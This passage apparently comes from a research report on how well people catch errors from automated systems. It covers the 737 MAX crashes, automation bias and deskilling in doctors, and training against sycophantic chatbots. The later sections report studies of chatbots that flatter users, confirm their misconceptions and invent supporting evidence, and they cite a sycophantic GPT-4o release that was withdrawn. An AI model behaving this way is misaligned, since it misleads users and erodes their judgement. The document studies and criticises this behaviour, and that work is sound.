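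The flight from Denpasar is the best evidence for this view, because its crew survived the same fault in the same aircraft while knowing no more about MCAS than the crew that died. The FAA concluded from that flight's data that an average crew with no prior awareness of the problem could work it out and handle it with existing procedures.

However, a third pilot was travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, and the House Committee credits him with recognising what was happening and telling the other two what to do. In its shorter account, the NTSB says only that the crew noticed the automatic trimming, so it is hard to know how much he contributed. But he could watch the aircraft because he did not have to hold the column, talk to controllers or work through checklists. In Skitka's experiments, adding a second person who was busy with other tasks did not reduce errors. A person with nothing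 else to do may be much more useful, although one flight cannot prove this.

The successful crew, on the Denpasar flight, also needed several MCAS activations to work out the solution. The NTSB concluded that the pilots on all three flights responded differently from what Boeing had assumed. The Denpasar flight shows that pilots could solve the problem, but it does not support the assumption that they would do so immediately.

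Inexperience does not explain the Lion Air crash well, since the captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s and the first officer more than 4,200. It may have mattered more on the Ethiopian flight, where the captain had over 5,500 hours on 737s but the first officer had only 207. Hours are a rough measure of skill, because pilots who mostly use the autopilot can lose some of their ability to fly manually. Better pilots might well have saved both aircraft, but Boeing sold the MAX to airlines worldwide, so its design had to be safe with the pilots those airlines employed.

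### The redesign and the new training

The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, 20 months after imposing it. It had identified seven safety problems.

| Problem | Required change |
|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could activate MCAS | The software compares both sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they disagree too much |
| MCAS reset whenever the pilot released the trim switch | MCAS can activate only once each time the angle becomes too high |
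| Repeated commands could overpower the control column | A limit on MCAS leaves pilots enough control with the column alone |
| Crews could not manage the fault and its many effects | The software changes, eight new or revised emergency procedures, and more training |
| The warning that the sensors disagree worked only if the airline had bought an optional gauge | The warning works on every MAX |
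| A rare computer failure also required a quick response from pilots | A monitor detects and stops the wrong commands |
| A repair shop had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor | Repairers make an extra check, and airlines test both sensors on every MAX before it returns to service |

The threshold for disagreement is 5.5 degrees. The sensors differed by about 20 degrees on both Lion Air flights and by 59 degrees on the Ethiopian flight, so the new software would have disabled MCAS on all three.

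The fourth problem concerned the pilots, and the FAA could have addressed it through training alone. Instead, it required that after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. It applied the same rule to the rare computer failure, which had not caused either crash. EU law similarly puts design ahead of training for high-risk AI systems.

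Even after the redesign, the FAA required all US airline pilots to complete special MAX training, including simulator sessions, before flying the aircraft. The new procedures addressed difficulties the crews had faced. The checklist for a runaway stabiliser now covers movement that is not continuous, and a note explains that flying more slowly makes the trim wheel easier to turn.

This time the FAA also checked its assumptions about pilots more thoroughly. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists workload tests with crews from four airlines in December 2019, and later trials of the proposed training with pilots who had varied experience of the MAX.

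### What the case says about training

Nobody had trained the pilots of the three flights to handle an MCAS failure, so the crashes cannot show how well such training works. They are a much more direct test of Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise and correct a fault they had never heard of, which failed on all three flights. Boeing could have answered its employee's 2012 question by comparing trained and untrained airline pilots in a simulator with all the alarms on. Neither the crash investigations nor the FAA's later tests made that comparison.

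Simulator practice would probably have helped. The Lion Air crew kept correcting the movement for minutes without turning off its source, and a crew that had practised the fault would have had a better chance of recognising that source. In the Berlin experiments, too, practice with a particular failure worked much better than a warning. The Ethiopian crew had received at most a warning, the directive, and they apparently identified the right switches. But the aircraft was already far out of trim, and turning the trim wheel, the only correction they had left, required more force than they could easily apply. Training could have taught them to restore the trim before cutting the power, but it could not have made the wheel easier to turn at that speed.

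The crashes also differ from automation bias as the laboratory studies measured it. The pilots felt the nose drop and fought it, so they did not overlook MCAS's actions or trust it too much, but they did not know what was causing the drop. To correct an automated system, a user has to notice the error, understand it and still be able to reverse it in time. The pass-through rate *p* leaves out errors that users notice but cannot reverse, so it would make the MAX look safer than it was.

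The directive shows why organisations so often turn to user-side interventions first. The FAA could issue it in nine days, whereas the redesign took two years. The FAA could also have grounded the aircraft until the redesign was ready, as it did after the second crash. Aviation Week reports that Boeing and the FAA had already decided that the software needed changes, but judged the risk too low to justify more than the directive in the meantime. They were again relying on pilots' responses without having tested them under realistic conditions.

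Once Boeing and the FAA understood the MAX's fault, it was unusually easy to correct. Engineers could trace it to one sensor and a few software rules, then test whether new rules removed it. AI developers can rarely remove a failure such as sycophancy so completely. Their users may therefore have to work with a partly corrected model for much longer, which gives developers even more reason to measure how well those users catch its errors.

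## Doctors and wrong AI advice: expertise, AI courses and fading skills

Doctors are better placed than most users to catch an AI system's errors because they can compare its advice with medical knowledge they acquired without it. The MAX pilots, by contrast, had to correct a system they had never heard of. To test whether doctors do catch errors, several research teams have deliberately given them wrong advice, in one case after a 20-hour course on AI. Other researchers have asked whether doctors who use AI every day gradually lose the skills they need to check it.

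### How far experience protects

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong, according to Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

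| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the groups differed by less than three percentage points. A hospital that only measured its staff's performance when the AI was correct would therefore see almost no benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Dratsch said in the Radiological Society of North America's *AI bias may impair accuracy* that he was surprised to see even highly experienced radiologists affected.

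The table probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the first column. To isolate the harm, researchers need to know how the same people perform without any suggestions. Sánchez also points out that the false suggestions were far more common than errors are in real clinical systems, and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

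A smaller study in the same review does include an unaided comparison. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service breast-screening programme examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. These specialists made omission errors on images they could often read correctly without help.

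In other tasks, experience protected doctors better. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers searched brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, the share of inexperienced readers' ratings that called the scan unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%. Each group gave only 30 such ratings, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the very experienced readers.

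The type of advice may explain part of this difference. An aneurysm detector marks a spot, and an expert can look there and see that it is a harmless branching of the artery. A suggested BI-RADS rating is an overall judgement, so checking it means reading the whole mammogram again. Sánchez proposes a similar explanation for why AI has helped doctors more with finding things in images than with open-ended diagnosis, though nobody has tested it directly.

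People without medical knowledge are much more vulnerable to wrong AI advice than doctors are. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which wrong but persuasive explanations from a language model reduced laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. A hospital's results with its doctors are therefore weak evidence of how patients would cope with the same model at home.

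### Judgement is harder to teach than caution

The evidence suggests that experience helps doctors judge when AI advice is wrong, rather than just making them more stubborn. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, medical students and doctors diagnosed ear infections with a made-up AI that was right 86% of the time. The students, and after them the least experienced doctors, were the most likely to follow the AI when it was wrong and to keep their own wrong diagnosis when it was right. A short course telling them to trust AI less would have reduced the first error at the risk of increasing the second, so they needed to get better at telling when the AI was right.

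*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* shows that clinicians can make mistakes by rejecting good advice. Clinicians assessed images of the ear and then saw an AI's diagnosis, which differed from theirs in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these, and were then right 95.9% of the time. In the 104 cases in which they rejected it, they were right only 31.7% of the time. Professors rejected the AI's diagnosis more often than residents did, but they were right in only 11 of the 26 cases in which they did so.

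After seeing the AI's advice, clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses across all the assessments. A course that made them reject the AI more often might have preserved some of the 46 correct diagnoses, but it would also have put the 384 corrections at risk.

### Prescribing with a drug reference one click away

Medical students also follow wrong advice when they could easily check it. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 Australian students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list of medicines contained one that the student should not have prescribed. One of these mistakes could have killed the patient, and five others were serious.

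For three patients the software gave no alerts, and for another three it correctly warned of the dangerous medicine. For the remaining three it missed the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check them against a drug reference. The students could open the reference directly from the alert.

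| Error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing the dangerous medicine (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Leaving out a safe medicine (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The students missed almost half of the dangerous medicines even without alerts, although they had the same reference and the researchers had advised them to use it. Faulty alerts raised the share they missed by about 29 percentage points, so the pass-through rate for these failures was 77.8%. Much of that rate reflects the students' limited knowledge or effort, which a lesson about automation would not have corrected.

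Correct alerts helped so much that even an imperfect system could be worth having. If both kinds of error count equally, these alerts would have done more good than harm as long as they were faulty for fewer than about a third of patients. This count is crude, because a lethal prescription is much worse than a missing medicine, but it explains why a hospital can sensibly keep an alert system even if its staff miss most of the system's failures.

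Lyell and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the task. Some patients had eight medicines instead of three, and the software sometimes interrupted the student with a dose calculation. Neither change had a measurable effect on automation bias. Earlier research had linked automation bias mainly to multitasking, but these students made the errors while working on one prescription without time pressure. Reducing doctors' distractions might therefore not solve the problem.

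Lyell and colleagues' warning may have been too reassuring. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* compared different descriptions of the same AI system, given to people who were using it to sort samples of dark and light cells. In the first phase, people told that the system was wrong 20% of the time had an error rate of 13% on the samples it misclassified. The rate was 20% among people told that it was correct 80% of the time, which means the same thing, and 29% among people told nothing. Lyell and colleagues' wording, "highly accurate, but occasionally" incorrect, resembles the less effective description, which emphasized how often the system was correct.

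A hospital could improve such a warning at no cost. However, the people sorting cells could find the right answer by looking carefully at the screen, which is rarely possible with a diagnosis. The result shows that wording can make people more willing to look, but many doctors would also need to know what to look for.

### A 20-hour course and three planted errors

AI literacy courses are meant to teach more than a warning can. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan for the study *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

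The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The group given sound recommendations averaged 84.9% and the group given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

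These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on each flawed case was about 28 points. That is a substantial loss for people who had recently spent 20 hours learning to evaluate AI output and were free to ignore it.

The trial can't show whether the course helped because, as Sánchez points out, both groups had taken it and there were no untrained physicians to compare them with. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30, in which case the course would have helped a lot. The trial does show that a considerable risk remained after training, which is enough to reject the claim that a 20-hour course makes wrong advice harmless.

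The same research group has run other trials of this kind. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* involved 60 physicians, all of whom had taken AI training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested 72 trained physicians, again with errors planted in three of six cases, and showed half of the physicians ratings of how accurate each recommendation was likely to be. The ratings raised scores by 7.6 points, so the training had left room for improvement, but this trial also had no untrained group.

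No published trial seems to have randomly assigned doctors to take an AI course or not and then compared how they handled wrong advice. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found only one randomised trial that bears on whether training protects doctors, the one with 44 physicians. Medical schools are meanwhile designing new lessons. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits, then worked through a diagnosis with a chatbot.

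The missing trial would not be difficult to design. Researchers could put half the doctors on a waiting list for the course, give everyone the same mixture of sound and flawed recommendations, and test them all again some months later. They would need many more than 44 doctors, because detecting that a course has halved an error is harder than detecting the error itself. They would also have to separately score the cases with sound recommendations, in case the course had only taught doctors to reject advice.

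Doctors who have not taken an AI course can also gain too little from a good model. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked on complex written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that the physicians had written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but did not test either explanation. A good course might therefore help most by teaching doctors when to change their minds.

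### Is it the AI, or just bad advice?

The harm in the Pakistan trial may have little to do with AI, because wrong information from any source could have the same effect. A physician who reads an error in a textbook or hears one from a respected colleague may also reach the wrong diagnosis. On this view, the trial shows that doctors use the information they get, and the term "automation bias" makes the result sound more specific to machines than it is.

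An experiment that Sánchez cites provides some direct evidence for this view. Researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

If this argument is right, doctors may benefit less from courses about AI than from learning how to weigh any second opinion, for example by asking which finding in the patient would contradict it. But the argument does not make wrong AI advice any less harmful to patients. A doctor may ask a colleague for advice a few times a week but consult a model about every patient. A colleague's mistake also usually stays within one department, whereas a popular model can give the same wrong answer to thousands of doctors. The developer can correct that answer for all of them, but no one can do the same for the mistakes of thousands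 of separate colleagues.

Doctors and models also sometimes make the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* measured how often this happens by running the AI in the background of some consultations without showing its suggestions. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) where they could see it and 19 of 47 (40.4%) where they could not.

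The difference between these figures was not statistically significant, so the AI's influence could have been small or quite large. But the second figure is a reason not to treat every shared error as a sign that the doctor followed the AI, since some cases mislead both. Doctors are a less reliable safety layer in such cases, because they are most likely to approve a wrong diagnosis that looked right to them from the start. They would need to know more about the disease, since training in how AI fails would not help much here.

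### Did AI make endoscopists worse?

If medical expertise is the main protection against wrong advice, hospitals need to know whether using AI erodes it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using an AI polyp detector in late 2021. The detector marks suspicious spots on the screen during a colonoscopy. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

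After the centres introduced the detector, they used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

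Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the detector and were less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved around the image less when they had AI help. Someone used to waiting for a marker might search less actively without the detector.

However, the detection rate on days with AI was 25.3%, below the 28.4% that the doctors had achieved before they had the detector, although this difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If only the detector had changed, the rate on AI days should have gone up. Either the doctors lost enough skill to cancel the detector's benefit, or something else lowered detection on days both with and without AI.

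Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the four centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. This could explain the decline in adenoma detection, because the new patients may have had fewer adenomas or busier doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent examining the bowel.

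Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, also makes this last criticism in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, because a faster examination can find fewer adenomas. Zhou adds that differences between the patients probably remained after the adjustment. The overall detection rate of 25.7% was also well below the US target of 35%, so the result may not apply to American doctors. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues call their own work hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials.

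A longer study suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on research by Okumura and colleagues, describes three years of follow-up and more than 4,700 colonoscopies at a single centre. After the centre introduced AI, detection without it did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients at the start improved even when the AI was off, while those who had found fewer stayed about the same. The research team included developers of the AI system, who had an interest in a reassuring result, so this study does not settle the question either.

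Clinicians can also learn from AI if it responds to their work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports on AI Consult, a tool that reviewed clinicians' decisions during patient visits and marked the most serious problems in red. Over time, clinicians who had the tool made fewer red-rated decisions even before it gave feedback. Because the tool itself did the rating, they may partly have learned to meet its criteria. But AI Consult gave feedback only after clinicians had made a decision, whereas a polyp detector does part of the search while the doctor is still looking. Showing advice after doctors have made their own judgement may therefore help preserve their skills.

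Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and may put the effort into something else, such as examining more of the bowel wall. They compare this to calculators and autopilots, and regard it as harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. This is a sensible way to think about efficiency, but hospitals that also expect doctors to catch the polyps the AI misses must preserve doctors' skill at searching for polyps.

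### What airline pilots forget

Aviation researchers have studied the same problem for longer and know more about which skills are at risk. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and scored how well each pilot managed without it.

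The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, although most rarely or never practised flying without any automated guidance. They made more speed and altitude errors than the autopilot, but few serious ones. They had much more trouble with the mental tasks that the computers normally handled. When they had to navigate with radio beacons instead of the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival and approach without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum permitted altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing.

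The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that announces such failures. Nearly every pilot noticed a problem and said so, but many did not identify it or prevent the consequences. When one altimeter gave a false reading, 12 of the 16 pilots followed it until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, even though other altimeters in the cockpit were correct. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 pilots slowed until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times.

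Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who had flown without automation, so they could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost. But their results fit those of a 1971 experiment in which student pilots stopped flying for four months. The students kept most of their hand-eye skills but became significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

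The skills that faded in these studies are the ones people need to supervise an automated system. Someone who checks an AI diagnosis has to notice inconsistencies, remember what else could explain the symptoms and decide which test would confirm the cause. If medicine resembles aviation, a surgeon's manual skills may stay reliable for years while a physician's ability to question a diagnosis declines much sooner. The pilots on the MAX flights also had to identify an unfamiliar fault from confusing instrument readings, which is closer to what Casner's pilots found difficult than to ordinary manual flying.

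The pilots' attention may matter as well. About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose thoughts drifted more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots can preserve their skills by actively following what the computer does, but some had fallen out of the habit. Alternatively, people who are easily distracted may make more mistakes whatever their past habits.

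### Why one course is not enough

To check AI advice, a doctor has to decide that it is worth checking and have the skill to check it. An AI literacy course mainly teaches doctors when to check. Doctors have traditionally maintained the skill by making diagnoses themselves, and AI can take over some of that practice. The pass-through rate *p* could therefore rise over the years even among doctors who remember the whole course.

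Doctors may not notice that their skills are fading. In the Berlin experiments, people checked more carefully after they had experienced the automation failing. But an endoscopist who overlooks a polyp that the detector also missed does not experience a failure, because the examination seems to have gone well. As doctors lose skill, they discover fewer of the AI's errors and so get fewer reminders to check.

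This is why hospitals would need to repeat the training, and doctors would have to practise the medical task without AI as well as attend another lecture about it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the system switched off, and separate records of how well staff perform with and without it. If performance without AI falls while performance with it stays high, the hospital knows that its doctors are becoming a weaker safeguard, even though patients are not yet doing any worse.

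Nobody knows how often doctors would need this practice. In aviation, the required interval depends on the skill. Casner and colleagues note that US pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but only six months if they want to fly by instruments, which demands more thinking. The Polish decline, if it was real, appeared within three months. Hospitals could set the interval from their own records if they collect enough unaided cases to tell a real decline from chance.

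The content of the practice matters too. Pilots in Casner's study who said their airline's recurrent training sometimes included puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others when the instruments failed, though with only seven such pilots, the study could have missed a real benefit. The researchers suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. That would fit the Berlin finding that practice helps mainly with the kind of failure people have met.

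*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes exercises that test whether people recognise mistakes in AI-generated advice, and discusses how hospitals might use them. Such drills could give doctors the experience of failure that ordinary work may not provide, and would let the hospital estimate *p*. The hospital would have to vary the planted mistakes and make sure none could affect a patient's treatment.

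Practising without AI can also harm patients. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, a polyp detector raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. At those rates, a centre that performed 1,000 colonoscopies a year and switched the detector off for a tenth of them would find adenomas in about 14 fewer patients a year. The harm could also be close to zero, because Zhou's own hospital tried a detector for three months and found no significant improvement. Simulators and recorded examinations avoid this problem, although doctors may search differently when they know no patient is involved.

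Repeated practice can only preserve a skill that someone already has. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring results on manual flying may not hold for future pilots if airlines reduce basic training, because the pilots they tested had all learned to fly with little automation. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter about the Polish study, raise the same concern about young endoscopists and recommend regular sessions without AI during their training. Doctors who train with the detector on from the first day may never learn to search well enough on their own to notice what it misses.

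## Teaching people to resist flattering chatbots and phishing emails

The planted errors in the Pakistan trial could surprise a physician who knew the relevant medicine, and surprise prompts people to check. Flattery and phishing rarely surprise people, because a sycophantic chatbot agrees with its user and a phishing email imitates a message the recipient expects. Training against either has to teach people to doubt things that seem right to them.

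### Why agreeable errors are harder to catch

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with simulated conversations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. The simulated user does not know which of two claims is true, such as that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In each round she states an opinion, the chatbot replies with one piece of evidence, and she updates her belief by the rules of probability. An impartial chatbot picks one of two available facts at random, while a sycophantic one gives whichever reply most strengthens the opinion she just stated, inventing evidence if necessary.

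In the simulations, each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood. A user who trusts the chatbot therefore shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5 toward one or the other after every reply. If she starts undecided, she is more than 99% sure of the falsehood once she has received twelve more replies for it than against it. This almost never happened within 100 rounds with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with a chatbot that always flattered her, because she became certain of whichever opinion she had voiced first.

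Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invented evidence at random, whatever the user thought. It misled some users too, but the flattering chatbot misled significantly more at every rate of invention. Random errors push a belief in both directions and partly cancel out, whereas flattering errors add up because each reply affects the opinion the user states next, which the chatbot then supports.

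Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence reduced the problem without removing it. With the probabilities above, a flattering chatbot limited to true facts can find one that supports a false belief in 64% of rounds, whereas an impartial chatbot would mention such a fact in 40%. A user who had learned to verify every claim would find nothing false in these replies.

Teaching the imaginary user about sycophancy also helped but did not fully protect her. An ideal reasoner still gains a great deal from knowing about the flattery, because if her assumptions about the chatbot are accurate, she will be wrong at most one time in a hundred when she is 99% sure. Real people may gain much less. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe after weeks of talking to a chatbot. His transcripts show that he eventually suspected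 the chatbot of flattering him, but his delusion continued.

### What flattery does to people's judgement

Flattery also affects people who are in no danger of delusion. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. They chose only posts where the forum's readers had decided the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

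The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Half talked to a chatbot that approved of what they had done, and the rest to one that disapproved. After eight exchanges, those who had received approval rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than the others did, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

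This comparison may overstate the harm, because disapproval could have made the other group unusually apologetic. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that presents several perspectives. In that study, flattery also made people's contact with other humans less rewarding. If that effect lasts, people may turn to the chatbot more often and hear fewer objections from friends.

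In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied flattering chatbots using a task with measurable results, whereas in a quarrel it is often debatable who was right. They asked 24 students with basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two faulty programs, each containing four planted mistakes. Each student worked on one program with a chatbot that confirmed their misconceptions and the other with a chatbot that corrected them. With the correcting chatbot, students closed 49% of the gap between the faulty program's performance and that of a fully repaired one. With the flattering chatbot, they closed 5%, which was not reliably better than zero.

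The students asked both chatbots similar questions and relied on them about equally often. Afterwards, 17 of the 24 did not mention any difference related to sycophancy, and they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable. Some noticed that one chatbot gave them fewer ideas but blamed their own questions. A course in writing better prompts could make this worse if it teaches people that bad answers always come from bad questions.

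The study is small. Bo and colleagues also instructed one chatbot to flatter, so ordinary products may do less harm. Students who often used AI were harmed less by the flattery, although they were no better at noticing it. One student said it was easy to spot wrong information in a field you know well, but said of this task, "I can't really tell."

### Warning people that a chatbot flatters

Some legislators want chatbots to carry warning labels. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested three labels on 2,610 people who talked to the same flattering chatbot about a real conflict. One group saw no label. The others saw one of three messages in a permanent banner above the conversation: that the chatbot was an AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that this agreement could also harm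 their relationships and well-being.

Telling people that the chatbot was an AI had no measurable effect. The two warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, but did not reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The warnings may still have had a small benefit, since the confidence intervals include a reduction of up to a fifth of a standard deviation in how right people felt.

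The labels did not change how understood and cared for people felt. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may influence people more through that feeling than through their opinion of the chatbot's accuracy, which would explain why lower trust did not reduce the chatbot's influence. People may also accept that chatbots flatter others while doubting that one has flattered them.

### The Milan experiment: lessons in prompting

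A label warns people about flattery but does not teach them how to prevent it. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, three researchers at the University of Milano-Bicocca report an experiment in which they tried to teach people a way to do so. They recruited 60 people online in four English-speaking countries, with an average age of 50 and little experience of chatbots. The participants ranked items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations, such as being stranded after an accident. They ranked the items on their own first, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final one for each situation.

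Participants worked through two situations, watched two short videos, and then worked through two more situations. The first video introduced everyone to AI literacy and warned them about sycophancy. In the second, 28 people learned five general rules for writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned more about sycophancy and five ways to counter it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism, and requesting evidence.

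The researchers compared all the rankings with those of experts. Participants' first rankings included an average of 2.2 items that were not on the experts' list. Each additional wrong item in a person's ranking was associated with about 0.26 more wrong items in the assistant's advice. People who knew less therefore got worse advice, even though they needed good advice most. Participants' final rankings were less accurate when the assistant repeated more of their mistakes.

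The lesson on sycophancy made the assistant less likely to put a wrong item in exactly the same position as the user had. Compared with the change after the general lesson, the odds fell by about three-quarters (odds ratio 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.73). But the assistant was no less likely to include the user's wrong items somewhere in its list. Moving a useless item from third place to fifth still leaves it in the advice, which may be why neither lesson made the final rankings measurably more accurate.

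Even the reduction in exact copying is uncertain. Before the lesson, the assistant had followed the order of users' wrong items more closely in the sycophancy group than in the other group. Unusually high values tend to fall when measured again, so part of the improvement may be chance. With only 60 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. And everyone saw the video warning about sycophancy, so comparing the groups cannot isolate the warning's effect.

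The researchers suggest that GPT-4o may have repeated the wrong items just because they were in the conversation, rather than to please the user. Language models tend to reuse words they have recently processed. If this explanation is right, asking for criticism will not help much once the user has typed in a ranking. Users would do better to ask for the assistant's ranking first and then compare it with their own.

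*Ask don't tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of advice. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the paper, the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic a model is. The advice could be useful for factual questions, but it is harder to follow when asking about a quarrel, because people can hardly describe what happened without revealing whose side they are on.

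Users can also change the chatbot's settings, such as its persona. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared several chatbot personas on more than 8,000 prompts. The default persona validated the user in 78% of its responses and an "objective" one in 50%. When 1,591 conflicts were presented from both sides, the default persona told both parties that they were not at fault in 25% of cases, and the objective persona in 19%. Changing the persona therefore affected the tone of the replies more than their consistency. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who tried such settings and special prompts, and moved to a different AI system when these did not work well enough.

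### Withdrawing a flattering model

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, from all users within days of releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing this version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had recognised the problem, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

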